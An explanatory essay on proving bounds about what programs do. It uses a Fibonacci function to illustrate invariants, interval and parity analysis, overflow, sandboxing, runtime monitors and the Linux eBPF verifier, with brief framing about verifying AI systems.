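# Bounding what a program can do without predicting its exact output

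## The difference between predicting an output and bounding it

We can often know a good deal about the result of a computation without carrying it out. For example, the product of 4,837 and 2,916 is positive because both factors are, and even because 2,916 is even. It ends in 2 because 7 times 6 is 42 and no other digits affect the last place. It is less than 15,000,000 because 4,837 is less than 5,000, 2,916 is less than 3,000, and 5,000 times 3,000 is 15,000,000. Each of these facts depends on only part of the input. Together they leave 1,500,000 candidates, so they don't determine the product, which is 14,104,692, but they do rule out −7, 311 and 20,000,000.

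Mathematicians have long bounded results without calculating them exactly. Cousot (2019), in *A Formal Introduction to Abstract Interpretation*, traces the rule of signs to Brahmagupta, a seventh-century Indian mathematician, who wrote that two negatives multiply to a positive. With this rule, someone can find the sign of a product without knowing the size of its factors. Abstract interpretation, the theory Cousot introduces, applies the same kind of reasoning to computer programs. Whether such bounds can hold for general AI systems is an open question. In an essay on predicting these systems, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that safety requires predicting whether their behaviour tends towards some target set of outcomes, but not predicting every output.

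### Traces and properties

A program is a text of instructions, and its input is the data it receives on a given run. As it runs, it passes through a sequence of states, each recording the value of every variable and the place in the text that execution has reached. The full sequence is called the trace of the run. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every trace as infinite by repeating the last state forever when a program stops, so that one definition covers both programs that finish and programs that are meant to keep running, such as operating systems.

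A property is a statement that is true or false of a program's possible runs, such as "never prints a negative number". Alpern and Schneider formally define a property as the set of traces that obey the statement. A program has the property when every trace it can produce is in the set. One property implies another when the first set is contained in the second. For example, any number greater than 42 is also positive, because the numbers above 42 are all in the set of positive numbers.

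Suppose a program reads a whole number x and prints x × x + 1. To predict what it will print on a particular run, we need to know x. If x is 12, the output is 145. But we can bound the output on every run without knowing x, because a square is never negative, so the output is always at least 1.

The probability of a violation is a separate question. If the program drops the "+ 1" and prints x × x, only the input x = 0 violates the requirement that the output be greater than zero. If inputs are chosen at random from 0 to 999,999, the chance of a violation is one in a million on each run, and the chance of at least one in a million runs is about 63 per cent. If the inputs come from a web form that turns an empty field into 0, violations may happen daily. Someone who wants to cause a violation will type 0 on the first attempt. The probability of failure therefore depends on the source of inputs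 as well as the program, and it can change even if the program doesn't. The statement about every run of x × x + 1 doesn't depend on the source of inputs.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that some specified bad event never happens, such as the program printing a negative number. On Alpern and Schneider's definition, if a trace violates the property, it does so by a definite step, and nothing the program does later can undo the violation. Formally, P is a safety property if, for every trace σ outside P, there is a step i such that the first i states of σ, followed by any continuation, still form a trace outside P.

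A liveness property says that something good eventually happens, for instance that the program eventually prints an answer. Alpern and Schneider define it as a property for which every finite beginning of a trace has at least one continuation that satisfies it. Watching a program for a finite time therefore cannot refute a liveness claim. After an hour of blank screen, an observer still cannot tell whether the program will answer in the next minute or never. A claim with a deadline can be refuted this way. "Prints an answer within ten seconds" is a safety property, because an observer knows after ten seconds whether the program has met it.

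Proofs of safety properties usually rely on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the program preserves. Proofs of liveness properties typically rely on a quantity that shrinks as the program runs and cannot shrink forever.

Safety requirements are easy to satisfy on their own. A standard example is mutual exclusion, which requires that two processes never run a certain stretch of code, the critical section, at the same time (both might be updating the same bank balance). Lamport, in *Liveness*, points out that an algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section trivially satisfies this requirement. A program that does nothing will pass most safety tests, so a safety proof is no evidence that a program is worth running. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example,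 "computes the right answer" combines the safety property "never stops with a wrong answer" with the liveness property "stops".

### Over-approximation and checkers that may abstain

The program that prints x × x + 1 has a run for every whole number, so nobody can inspect them all. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* illustrates a way around this with a graph that has time on the horizontal axis and the values of the program's variables on the vertical axis. Each possible run is a curve, and a red zone marks the states that must never occur. The program is safe if no curve enters the zone. In general, the full set of curves cannot be computed, but it may be possible to shade a band with a simple outline that covers them all. If the band misses the red zone, every curve must miss it too, which proves the program safe without anyone drawing a single curve. The band is an over-approximation,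 a set of behaviours that contains everything the program can do and is simpler to describe than the exact set. Testing examines only some of the curves, so one that was not examined may still enter the zone.

A bound can include behaviour the program never shows. Suppose a program computes x × x + 1 for x between −3 and 3, and a checker tracks only the smallest and largest value each quantity could have. If it treats x × x as the product of two unrelated numbers in that range, it has to allow for −3 times 3, so it puts the square between −9 and 9 and the output between −8 and 10. The real outputs run from 1 to 10. If the checker is trying to prove that the output is always positive, it will warn about values that never occur, which Cousot calls a false alarm. Splitting the inputs into negative, zero and positive removes the false alarm, because the square is then positive, zero and positive,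 and adding 1 makes the output positive in every case. This finer analysis has three cases to work through instead of one range, and on a large program the number of cases can become unmanageable. In a lecture at IBM Research, Cousot (2006) described the aim as an approximation precise enough to imply the desired property and coarse enough to compute efficiently.

A checker is sound if it never approves a program that lacks the property, and complete if it approves every program that has it. Either is easy to get alone, since a checker that approves nothing is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation* that an automatic tool that always finishes cannot be both for most properties of interest, because the questions are undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers them correctly for every program. Where a wrong approval would be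 dangerous, it is sensible to give up completeness, so the checker returns either "approved" or "don't know".

A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" is still useful if there is a sensible fallback. Cousot gives the example of a compiler, the program that translates source text into machine instructions. Before each use of an array (a numbered row of memory cells), many languages test that the index is not negative. The test takes time, so a compiler can leave it out wherever an analysis of signs shows that the index cannot be negative. Where the analysis is inconclusive, the compiler keeps the test, and the program runs a little slower than it might have. If the analysis wrongly approved removing a test, however, the program could read or overwrite memory outside the array. "Don't know" answers can also be rare. Cousot reports that tools with very few false alarms, or none, were already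 in industrial use by 2008 for particular families of programs and properties.

### Grounds for confidence

People can have quite different reasons for saying that a program will never do something. One is a proof about the code. For example, the proof that x × x + 1 is positive covers every input, including any that an adversary picks, and anyone who doubts it can check the steps.

Reading the code is unnecessary when the program has no means of doing the thing in question. A pocket calculator without a radio cannot send an email, even if someone replaces its program with a malicious one. A proof about the original program would not cover the replacement. The argument from missing means depends on a list of the ways the device can affect anything outside itself, such as a display or a beeper. It fails if the list is wrong or goes out of date, as it would if the owner connected the calculator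 to a computer by cable.

The most common reason to believe that a program will stay within a bound is that it has run many times without violating the bound. This is weak evidence for a claim about every run. The program that prints x × x, for example, has a single bad input in a million, and ten thousand random tests would miss that input about 99 times in 100. Ten thousand clean runs do support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the violation rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but only if future inputs come from the same source as the past ones. Tests also have the advantage of running the real machine, whereas a proof applies to a description of it.

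### The specification and the trusted base

Formally verifying a program means proving that it does what its specification says. The specification is an exact written statement of what the program is supposed to do, and it can be very short. Heizmann (2011) wrote a small test program for verification software. The program's entire specification is that its result is at least zero. It ignores its input, and each call arbitrarily returns 0, returns 1, or makes two further calls to itself and returns their sum. The program may never finish and computes nothing useful, but it meets its specification. Proving that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is the right one.

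The trusted base is everything that must work as described for a guarantee to hold: the programming language, the compiler, the hardware, the configuration, and the checker. The proof about x × x + 1, for example, assumes that the program's numbers are the whole numbers of school arithmetic. In Java, the standard integer occupies 32 bits, cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and wraps round to the negative end of its range when a result is too large. With x = 46,341, the program prints −2,147,479,014 in Java, even though the algebra is correct for ordinary whole numbers. Cousot notes the same problem in Java's function for removing a minus sign, which returns a negative number when its input is the lowest integer the machine can represent, because that integer has no positive counterpart.

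Errors of this type have destroyed expensive equipment. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Miné (2012), in *Introduction*, the opening slides of a course on abstract interpretation, attributes the loss to the conversion of a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer too small to hold it. Nothing in the program caught the error, and the computer switched off. Cousot also lists the failure of a Patriot missile system, caused by rounding, and the loss of a Mars orbiter, caused by a confusion of units. The orbiter's loss illustrates a gap in the specification more than a fault in the machine, since a proof that a program computes the right number cannot expose a mismatch of units that the specification never mentions.

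The trusted base also includes the hardware. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical proof that a program cannot change a particular memory cell, based on the circuit diagram of an ordinary computer and the theory of transistors. The proof covers only the computer as the diagram represents it. In some real memory chips, rapid repeated access to one row of cells disturbs the charge in adjacent rows and can flip a cell the program never wrote to.

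The checker can also be wrong, because it is itself a program built on somebody's reasoning. An early published version of the rule of signs for programs, by the computer scientist Michel Sintzoff, counted zero as positive and treated a positive times a negative as negative. By that rule, 0 times −1 is negative, when it is actually zero. A checker relying on the rule could class a quantity that is zero as strictly negative and approve a division by it. Cousot (2024) recalls finding this and other mistakes in papers that preceded his own work on abstract interpretation, which came with a general proof that the analysis was correct.

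## The Fibonacci program that never prints a negative number

The Fibonacci sequence starts with 0 and 1, and every later number is the sum of the two before it: 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. This Python function returns the number at position n, counting the initial 0 as position 0.

```
def fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for step in range(n):
        a, b = b, a+b
    return a
```

The function sets a to 0 and b to 1, then repeats one step n times. In each step, a takes the old value of b, and b takes the sum of the two old values. With n = 5, the pair (a, b) goes from (0, 1) through (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5) to (5, 8), and the function returns 5. Arbital's *Rice's Theorem*, an online introduction, uses the same loop in a proof about the limits of program checkers.

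In *Question(s)*, a thread on a Python mailing list, Stemper (2023) replied to someone who thought that no program could be provably correct. He wrote that a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers could be, although no such proof is possible for a huge set of programs. People arguing about AI have made the same point with even simpler programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, uses a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. A reply in the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* uses one that consists of "return 0". The output of those two programs is obvious from their code. The Fibonacci program is a better test because hardly anyone knows its thousandth output, but we can still be sure that it isn't negative.

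### Proof by invariant

The property to prove is that the function, which returns a, never returns a negative number. The condition "a is at least 0" is true at every step, but it isn't enough for a proof because the next value of a is the current value of b, which could be negative under this condition. For example, the pair (0, −5) satisfies the condition, and one step turns it into (−5, −5). The program never reaches (0, −5), but the condition on a alone doesn't rule it out.

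For a to be at least 0 after the next step, b must be at least 0 now, so we try the stronger condition "a and b are both at least 0". It holds at the start, when a is 0 and b is 1. If it holds before a step, it also holds after the step, because the new a is the old b and the new b is the sum of two numbers that are at least 0. It therefore holds after any number of steps, so the function never returns a negative value.

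This argument holds for any n. If n is 10^100, no computer could finish the loop, and the answer would have about 2 × 10^99 digits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (around 10^80). The answer would still not be negative. Whether the function returns at all is a separate question, one of liveness. In principle it always does, because the number of steps remaining falls by one each time, but that proof doesn't show how long it would take.

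### Size and last digit

Invariants can also bound the size of the result. After i steps, a and b are both at most 2^i. This is true at the start, because 2^0 is 1. If both numbers are at most 2^i, their sum is at most twice that, which is 2^(i+1). The millionth Fibonacci number is therefore at most 2^1,000,000, which has 301,030 digits. The Fibonacci number itself has 208,988 digits.

The bound is loose because it allows a to be as large as b, although a is always one step behind. A better bound uses the golden ratio φ, about 1.618, which satisfies φ² = φ + 1. After i steps, a is at most φ^(i−1) and b is at most φ^i. The next b is then at most φ^(i−1) + φ^i, which equals φ^(i+1), so the bound carries over to the next step. The same argument shows that, from the first step on, a is at least φ^(i−2) and b is at least φ^(i−1).

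Together, these put the millionth Fibonacci number between φ^999,998 and φ^999,999, or roughly between 1.67 × 10^208,987 and 2.70 × 10^208,987. Every whole number in that range has exactly 208,988 digits and begins with a 1 or a 2.

The last digit is easier to find, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added. We can therefore run the loop on last digits alone. There are only 100 possible pairs of last digits, so some pair must recur within 100 steps, and from then on the digits repeat. Each step is reversible (the old b is the new a, and the old a is the new b minus the new a), so the first pair to recur must be the starting pair, 0 and 1. This happens after 60 steps. Dividing a million by 60 leaves a remainder of 40, so the millionth number ends in 5, like the fortieth (102,334,155), and is therefore odd. Dividing 10^100 by 60 also leaves 40,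 so the 10^100th number, which no computer could ever print, ends in 5 as well.

We now know the length of the millionth number and its last digit, and have narrowed its first digit to two possibilities. That still leaves about 10^208,986 candidates, none of them negative.

### Interval analysis

A person had to come up with each of these invariants. In *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, Cousot (2024) begins his history of the field with a 1973 summer school that his colleague and co-author Radhia Cousot attended. There Edsger Dijkstra showed how to prove programs correct by working backwards from the desired result to invent invariants. Interval analysis finds some invariants automatically by running the program on ranges of numbers instead of single numbers.

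For the Fibonacci loop, the analysis keeps one range for a and one for b. These ranges are meant to cover every value the variables can have at the top of the loop, whatever n is. At the start, a's range is 0 to 0 and b's is 1 to 1. In one step, a takes b's old range. The lower end of b's new range is the sum of the two old lower ends, and the upper end is the sum of the two old upper ends. After the first step, both ranges are 1 to 1.

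Execution can reach the top of the loop from the start of the program or from an earlier step, so the ranges have to cover both cases. The analysis joins the old and new ranges by taking the smallest range that contains both. For a, joining 0 to 0 with 1 to 1 gives 0 to 1. The analysis then runs another step from the joined ranges.

Joining alone never finishes on this program. The upper end of b's range goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, because the analysis is calculating the Fibonacci sequence. Widening avoids this. When a joined range reaches further than it did on the previous pass, the analysis moves the end that changed to infinity (or minus infinity, for a lower end) and leaves the other end alone.

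| Passes | a, joining only | b, joining only | a, with widening | b, with widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 to 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 to ∞ | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to ∞ | 1 to ∞ |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 0 to ∞ | 1 to ∞ |
| 4 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 5 | unchanged | unchanged |

With widening, the third pass changes nothing, and the analysis stops with a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 1. Widening is in effect a guess, and the final pass confirms it. The ranges contain the starting values, and any step that starts inside them ends inside them, so they form an invariant. This invariant is slightly stronger than the one we found by hand, which had b ≥ 0 instead of b ≥ 1.

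Widening can also throw away useful information. Suppose a loop starts with x at 0 and adds 1 as long as x is less than 6. The variable never goes above 6, but widening sets the upper end of its range to infinity. One more pass, called narrowing, restores the limit of 6, because only values below 6 can enter the body of the loop, and they leave it as at most 6. Narrowing doesn't help with the Fibonacci loop, where n can be anything and the true range has no upper end.

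Radhia and Patrick Cousot published the general theory, abstract interpretation, in a 1977 conference paper. They turn a program into a system of equations. For the Fibonacci loop, the equation requires the ranges at the top of the loop to equal the starting ranges joined with the result of one step. A solution is called a fixpoint because putting it through the equation leaves it unchanged. The "joining only" columns of the table show successive steps toward the smallest solution. For some analyses, such a sequence reaches the solution after finitely many passes. For sequences that never end, the Cousots introduced approximation methods that do end, and showed that the results remain consistent with what the program does. The theory applies to more than ranges, and the Cousots concluded that it unified program analyses that had seemed unrelated. Researchers now also use interval arithmetic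 to bound the outputs of neural networks.

### A property that intervals miss

Suppose someone extends the program so that at each step it divides by b² − ab − a². Dividing by zero would stop the program, so we want to know that this expression is never 0. With a at least 0 and b at least 1, interval arithmetic gives b² a range of 1 to infinity, and ab and a² each a range of 0 to infinity. Subtracting the last two ranges from the first could give any number, including 0, so the checker has to warn of a possible division by zero.

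The warning is a false alarm. At the start, a is 0 and b is 1, so the expression is 1. To see what one step does to it, put b in place of a and a + b in place of b:

(a + b)² − b(a + b) − b² = a² + ab − b² = −(b² − ab − a²)

Each step of the loop only changes the sign of b² − ab − a², so its value goes 1, −1, 1, −1 for as long as the loop runs. The invariant "b² − ab − a² is 1 or −1" relates the two variables, whereas intervals bound each one separately. For example, the intervals allow a = 1 and b = 3, but the program never produces this pair because the expression would be 5.

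A simpler analysis also proves that the expression is never 0, without any algebra. It tracks only whether a and b are even or odd. The program starts with a even and b odd. After one step both are odd, after two a is odd and b is even, and after three a is even and b is odd again, so they are never both even. In all three cases b² − ab − a² is odd, so it cannot be 0. There are only four combinations of even and odd, so the analysis always finishes without widening. It has to track these combinations because each variable is sometimes even and sometimes odd, so analyzing the two separately would rule nothing out.

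The designer of a checker has to decide which facts it will track. Intervals prove that the result is never negative, but parity (whether a number is even or odd) can't do so alone, because negative numbers are even or odd too. A checker can track both and use each to refine the other as it runs. In an example from Cousot (2015), an interval analysis finds that x is between 0 and 100, and a parity analysis finds that x is odd. The interval analysis can then continue with 1 to 99, which may avoid an unnecessary widening. This isn't possible if the two analyses run separately and their results are combined only at the end.

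### A looser program that covers the exact one

A checker can sometimes prove the bound for a simpler program that includes every behaviour of the real one. The usual recursive version of Fibonacci returns 0 if n is 0, returns 1 if n is 1, and otherwise calls itself on n − 1 and n − 2 and adds the answers. The test program by Heizmann has the same three branches but chooses between them arbitrarily. Each call finishes with this check:

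```
assert(res >= 0)
```

Here res is the result of the call. According to the comment at the top of the file, the program's control structure is similar to that of a companion file, fibonacci.bpl. The first line marks the program as safe, so if a verifier reports a possible violation, the report is a false alarm.

The proof is by induction on the calls. A call that makes no further calls returns 0 or 1. A call that makes two further calls returns their sum, which is at least 0 if both results are. Since the test program can choose any branch at each call, it can make the same choices as the recursive Fibonacci program does for any particular n. Every result of the Fibonacci program is therefore also a possible result of the test program, so none is negative. The test program can also return 4, by adding four ones, although 4 isn't a Fibonacci number. Such extra results don't affect this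 proof because they are also at least 0. However, the test program couldn't be used to prove that the Fibonacci program never returns 4.

### Numbers that wrap or round

In all of these proofs, a and b are whole numbers that can grow without limit, as Python's integers can while there is memory to hold them. Java's 32-bit integers wrap around above about 2.1 billion. The 46th Fibonacci number, 1,836,311,903, is the last that fits. The 47th is 2,971,215,073, so a Java version of the loop returns that number minus 2^32, or −1,323,752,223. With 64-bit integers, the same thing happens at the 93rd number.

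The proof fails at the step where it adds two numbers that are at least 0 and concludes that the sum is at least 0. This is true of whole numbers but not of signed 32-bit integers. After the first failure, even a positive answer can be wrong. The 48th number comes out as 512,559,680 instead of 4,807,526,976. With unsigned 32-bit integers, which have no negative values, the program could never return a negative number, but it would still get the 48th number wrong.

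Even when this property fails on a machine with wrapping integers, the expression b² − ab − a² keeps alternating between 1 and −1, including after a and b have become wrong. Wrapping adds or subtracts multiples of 2^32, and the algebra showing that the expression only changes sign still works when results shift by such multiples.

Floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of leading digits and round off the rest, have the opposite effect. JavaScript uses them for ordinary arithmetic, with 53 binary digits of precision. Adding two floating-point numbers that are at least 0 never gives a negative result, so the program still never prints a negative number. But after 40 steps, b² is 27,416,783,093,579,881, which is too long to store exactly, and so are ab and a². The computer rounds all three before subtracting, and gets exactly 0 for b² − ab − a².

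| Arithmetic | Result is never negative | b² − ab − a² is never 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers without limit | holds | holds |
| 32-bit wrapping integers | fails first at n = 47 | holds |
| 64-bit wrapping integers | fails first at n = 93 | holds |
| 64-bit floating point | holds | fails first at n = 40 |

Both proofs are correct for whole numbers. The failures come from assuming that the machine's arithmetic works the same way. *On the Unreliability of Programs* describes how even a check that x + x = 2x can go wrong in real software. Its author reports that every line of code they have written seemed to have at least a one-in-trillions chance of being wrong in some important way. This is a personal judgement, but it is a sensible warning against treating a proved result as certain to happen on a real computer.

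The solution to wrapping is to prove the property for the arithmetic the machine really uses. In a lecture at ETH Zurich, Cousot (2009) covers mathematical invariants and machine invariants as separate topics. A sound checker for 32-bit integers has to allow for sums that wrap, so on the Fibonacci loop it would correctly warn that b might become negative, and it would not approve the program.

The programmer can then limit n to at most 45, so the loop makes at most 45 passes and the analysis can follow every pass using joins, without widening. This shows that b never exceeds 1,836,311,903, which fits, so nothing wraps and the original proof applies. With the looser bound of 2^i, a checker could verify the program only for n up to 30, because 2^31 is already too large. The program would have to refuse the fifteen inputs from 31 to 45, even though it could handle them safely.

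When n = 46, the loop returns the correct 46th number, but its final step also calculates the 47th, which overflows, and stores it in b. The program never uses that value, so the overflow is harmless in Java. C doesn't define what happens when a signed integer overflows, so in C the limit should be 45.

### Negative inputs

In the Python function above, a negative n makes the loop run zero times, and the result is 0. Recursive versions can behave differently. *AI programmer input to fix a program* (qnighy, 2022) is a request for an AI programmer to fix a recursive Fibonacci function that crashed on fib(−1). The function kept subtracting from n and never reached 0 or 1, so the calls piled up until the computer ran out of room for them. The post includes a corrected version, which returns fib(n + 2) − fib(n + 1) for negative n.

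This is a reasonable repair, since it continues the sequence backwards using the same rule that generates it forwards. It stops the crash, but it also removes the guarantee that the result is never negative. Although fib(−1) = 1 − 0 = 1, fib(−2) is fib(0) − fib(−1) = −1, and fib(−4) is −3.

The earlier proof assumed that the function only adds, but the new branch subtracts. The old and new versions return the same results for inputs of 0 and above, so tests that used only those inputs would not detect the change. A programmer who wants to keep the repair can still prove the narrower property that the result is at least 0 whenever n is at least 0. A program that prints fib(n) for a number the user types then has to reject negative inputs before it calls the function.

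## The Fibonacci program that never accesses the internet

We had to follow the values of a and b to prove that the Fibonacci program never returns a negative number, but we don't need to follow any values to be sure that it never accesses the internet. Even if the additions wrapped around at 32 bits, or the repaired version returned −3 for a negative input, the program wouldn't connect to anything. This claim is about the program's effects on the world, and we usually justify such a claim by showing that the program has no means of producing the effect.

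"Never opens a network connection" is a safety property if the trace records the program's actions as well as its variables. "Never accesses the internet" is vaguer. When a program prints a Fibonacci number, the digits go to the operating system, which may show them on the screen, save them in a file or, if the user has logged in from another computer, send them over a network. In that last case the digits cross the internet even though the program contains no networking code. We can hope to establish from the program only the narrower claim that it opens no connection itself.

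### Reading the code

The function fib consists of assignments, additions, a loop and a single call to range. Python's networking functions are in modules that a program has to import, and fib imports nothing.

Even for a function as short as fib, reading only its own lines isn't quite enough to prove that it never accesses the internet. Another part of the program could redefine range. Python's built-in range also accepts any object that has a method for converting it to an integer. It runs that method, which can contain any code, including code that opens a connection. The claim about fib therefore assumes that range has its usual meaning and that n is an ordinary integer. Checking these assumptions requires reading the rest of the program. Searching the program for the names of networking functions is less reliable, since a Python program can build a string while it runs and then execute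 it as code.

### Types that separate calculation from input and output

In some languages the compiler can do most of this reading. In Haskell, a function that takes an integer and returns an integer can normally only calculate. Anything that prints, reads a file or opens a connection has a type marked IO, for input and output, and any function that performs such an action must be marked too. If fib has the type "integer to integer", then none of the functions it uses can open a connection.

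The mark is an over-approximation, since a function marked IO might only read the clock. Haskell has a function that removes the mark, for programmers who are sure that an action is harmless. The main Haskell compiler has a mode that rejects code using this function. Outside that mode, the type's reliability depends on the programmers who wrote the code.

### WebAssembly modules

WebAssembly is a low-level instruction format that web browsers and servers use to run code they don't trust. Its instructions do arithmetic, move data around in the module's own memory and call functions. No instruction opens a file or a network connection. According to CNCF TAG Security's *WasmEdge Security Self-assessment*, a module can interact with its environment only by calling functions it imports from the host, the software running it. A Fibonacci module needs no imports, because the host can pass it n and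 receive a number back. The module's file lists its imports, so anyone can confirm that there are none without reading the rest of the file.

WASI is a standard set of functions through which WebAssembly programs use files, clocks and networks. WASI's *Security* page contrasts it with Linux and Windows, where a program inherits the permissions of the user who starts it. On those systems, a tampered-with Fibonacci program could upload the user's documents. Under WASI, a program starts with no outside access, and the host grants each kind separately. In the newer versions, files, networking and clocks are separate imports, and a program without the network import cannot open a socket (one end of a network connection). In the first version, a module imports a general set of functions that work only on resources the host has already opened for it. The import list then doesn't show whether the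 module can use the network, so we have to look at how the host started it.

We also have to look at what the host's functions do. If a host provides a function that writes to a log on a remote server, a module can use it to send data over the internet. WebAssembly's *Security* page says that each module is subject to the policies of the host that embeds it.

### System-call filters and missing hardware

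An ordinary Linux program cannot operate the network card directly. It has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A facility called seccomp can restrict which system calls a program may make. Its strictest mode allows only four: reading from and writing to files that are already open, exiting, and returning from an interruption. A Fibonacci program that has finished loading and has enough memory can run with only these. In the more flexible mode, the user supplies a small filter program, which the kernel checks with two verifiers in turn, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page.

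Linux treats an open connection much like an open file, so a program that starts with a connection already open can still send data over it, even in the strictest mode. A filter on one program also doesn't restrict other programs, so if the Fibonacci program saves its result in a folder that a backup service uploads, the result will still reach the internet.

Removing the network hardware restricts every program on the machine, even if the operating system is faulty or malicious. As with the pocket calculator, the list of ways out of the machine has to be complete, because a machine without a network card or radio may still have a socket for memory sticks.

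### What a monitor can enforce

A system-call filter intervenes just before a program takes a forbidden step. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies such a mechanism can enforce. Schneider's monitor checks each step before the program takes it and stops the program if the step would break the policy. It has no information about the program's future steps or what the program would have done on other inputs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it would ever try to connect to the internet. But the monitor only has to recognize an attempt when one occurs, so its guarantee also covers programs that nobody has read.

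One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, which might prevent it from leaking the file's contents. The monitor only needs to track whether the program has read a file.

| | About to read a file | About to send a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any file read | allow, and remember the read | allow | allow |
| After a file read | allow | stop the program | allow |

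Schneider proves that monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor checks one run at a time, and it must rely on the steps so far because the program might stop at any moment. If it rejects a run, it must do so at some definite step. These requirements together define a safety property. In another of his examples, a customer pays a seller for a service. A monitor can block everything the seller does next except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it.

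A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. "Prints an answer within ten seconds" is a safety property, but stopping the program doesn't keep the ten seconds from running out. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a limit on the number of steps, because it can stop the program before the program exceeds the limit.

A policy that a program's messages reveal nothing about a secret file isn't a safety property, because we can't tell from a single run whether the program violated it. Suppose a program sends the number 5. To know whether this reveals anything, we need to know what it would have sent if the file had been different. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter policy, such as no sending after reading the file, but this also stops programs that would have sent something harmless.

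The guarantee assumes that the monitor can stop the program, that the program cannot tamper with the monitor, and that the monitor sees every relevant step. Schneider warns that a large system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. Watching every machine instruction would be slow, but monitoring system calls adds little overhead because the program already has to hand control to the kernel there.

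### An interpreter that can run any program

An interpreter is a program that carries out the instructions of another program. This one handles a language with only two instructions, which work on a row of numbered registers, each holding a whole number:

```
def run(program, reg):
    line = 0
    while line < len(program):
        op, r, target = program[line]
        if op == "add":
            reg[r] += 1
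            line += 1
        elif reg[r] > 0:
            reg[r] -= 1
            line += 1
        else:
            line = target
    return reg[0]
```

The "add" instruction increases a register by 1. The other instruction decreases a register by 1 or, if the register is already 0, jumps to another line. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that machines this simple can calculate anything that any computer can, given enough time and memory. The Fibonacci program uses eleven instructions and five registers.

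On each pass through the loop, the interpreter reads an instruction and then changes a register, the line number, or both. None of these steps opens a network connection, so the program can't access the internet no matter how many passes it runs. This argument assumes only that the program and the registers are plain lists of text and whole numbers, so it applies to every program in the language, including malicious ones and ones whose results nobody can predict.

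Someone could translate a web browser's calculations into this language, but the browser's network calls would have no equivalent. The translated browser could compute how to display a page stored in its registers, but it couldn't fetch one.

The interpreter also guarantees that no register becomes negative if they all start at 0 or above, because it subtracts only from numbers greater than 0. We had to find an invariant for the particular loop in the original Fibonacci program, but this guarantee covers every program the interpreter runs. It doesn't ensure that a program will return the right number or finish. The interpreter could count its passes and stop after a million so that every run ends, but some runs would end without an answer.

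A language this limited isn't very useful for real work. Each added instruction for printing, opening files or sending messages needs its own check. If the language had a "send" instruction, the interpreter could consult a monitor like Schneider's before carrying it out.

### The eBPF verifier

Interpreting a program and monitoring its steps both slow it down. If we can prove before a program runs that it obeys the policy, we don't need to monitor it. Linux takes this approach with eBPF, a facility introduced in 2014 that lets users load small programs into the kernel. Some of these programs filter network traffic, and others are monitors that run whenever another program tries to open a connection or send data. Because they run inside the kernel, a stray write to memory by one of them could crash or compromise the whole machine.

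*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes the verifier that checks each program when a user loads it. If the verifier cannot establish that the program is safe, Linux refuses to load it. The verifier simulates the program's possible paths and tracks what each register could contain. To make sure that programs end, it rejects any program that would require it to explore more than a set number of instructions. A program may call only the kernel functions on a list for its type.

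The verifier keeps ranges for each register, like those in the interval analysis of the Fibonacci loop. If a program tests whether a value is greater than 8, the lower end of the range becomes 9 on the "yes" path, and the upper end becomes 8 on the "no" path. The verifier also records which binary digits it has established. The pattern 01x0, with x for an unknown digit, covers 4 and 6. The parity analysis tracked only the last binary digit.

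The verifier can approve a program that is still a bad idea to run. Gbadamosi and colleagues use an example program that drops all incoming UDP traffic over IPv4, a common kind of traffic, which would stop most computers from looking up website addresses. The verifier approves it because the safety properties protect the kernel, and dropping traffic doesn't harm the kernel.

The verifier also rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records, one after the other, into 800 bytes of memory. If the first record takes up 300 bytes, the program allows the second at most 500, so together they always fit. The verifier calculates separate ranges for the second record's starting position and its length, and both ranges are 0 to 800. It adds the upper limits, gets 1,600 and rejects the program. This is the same kind of false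 alarm as the one about b² − ab − a².

One proposed remedy is to let a program outside the kernel search for a proof whenever the verifier gets stuck. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the kernel needs only a proof checker. For the 800-byte example, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. The safety of this arrangement depends on the checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 errors in the checker of one such add-on, some of which could have led Linux to accept unsafe programs. They wrote a replacement with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs, and found it 1.3 times as fast overall. The replacement still relies on the correctness of the existing verifier, the C compiler and the descriptions of C and the kernel used in the proof.

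*Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) notes that researchers have also found faults in the existing verifier's range analysis and used formal methods to correct them. Gbadamosi and colleagues report that attackers repeatedly exploited eBPF vulnerabilities when ordinary users could load programs. The developers responded by turning off that access by default, so Linux no longer relies on the verifier alone to keep out malicious programs. As of 2024, the verifier had no comprehensive proof of soundness, and it changed with every kernel release.

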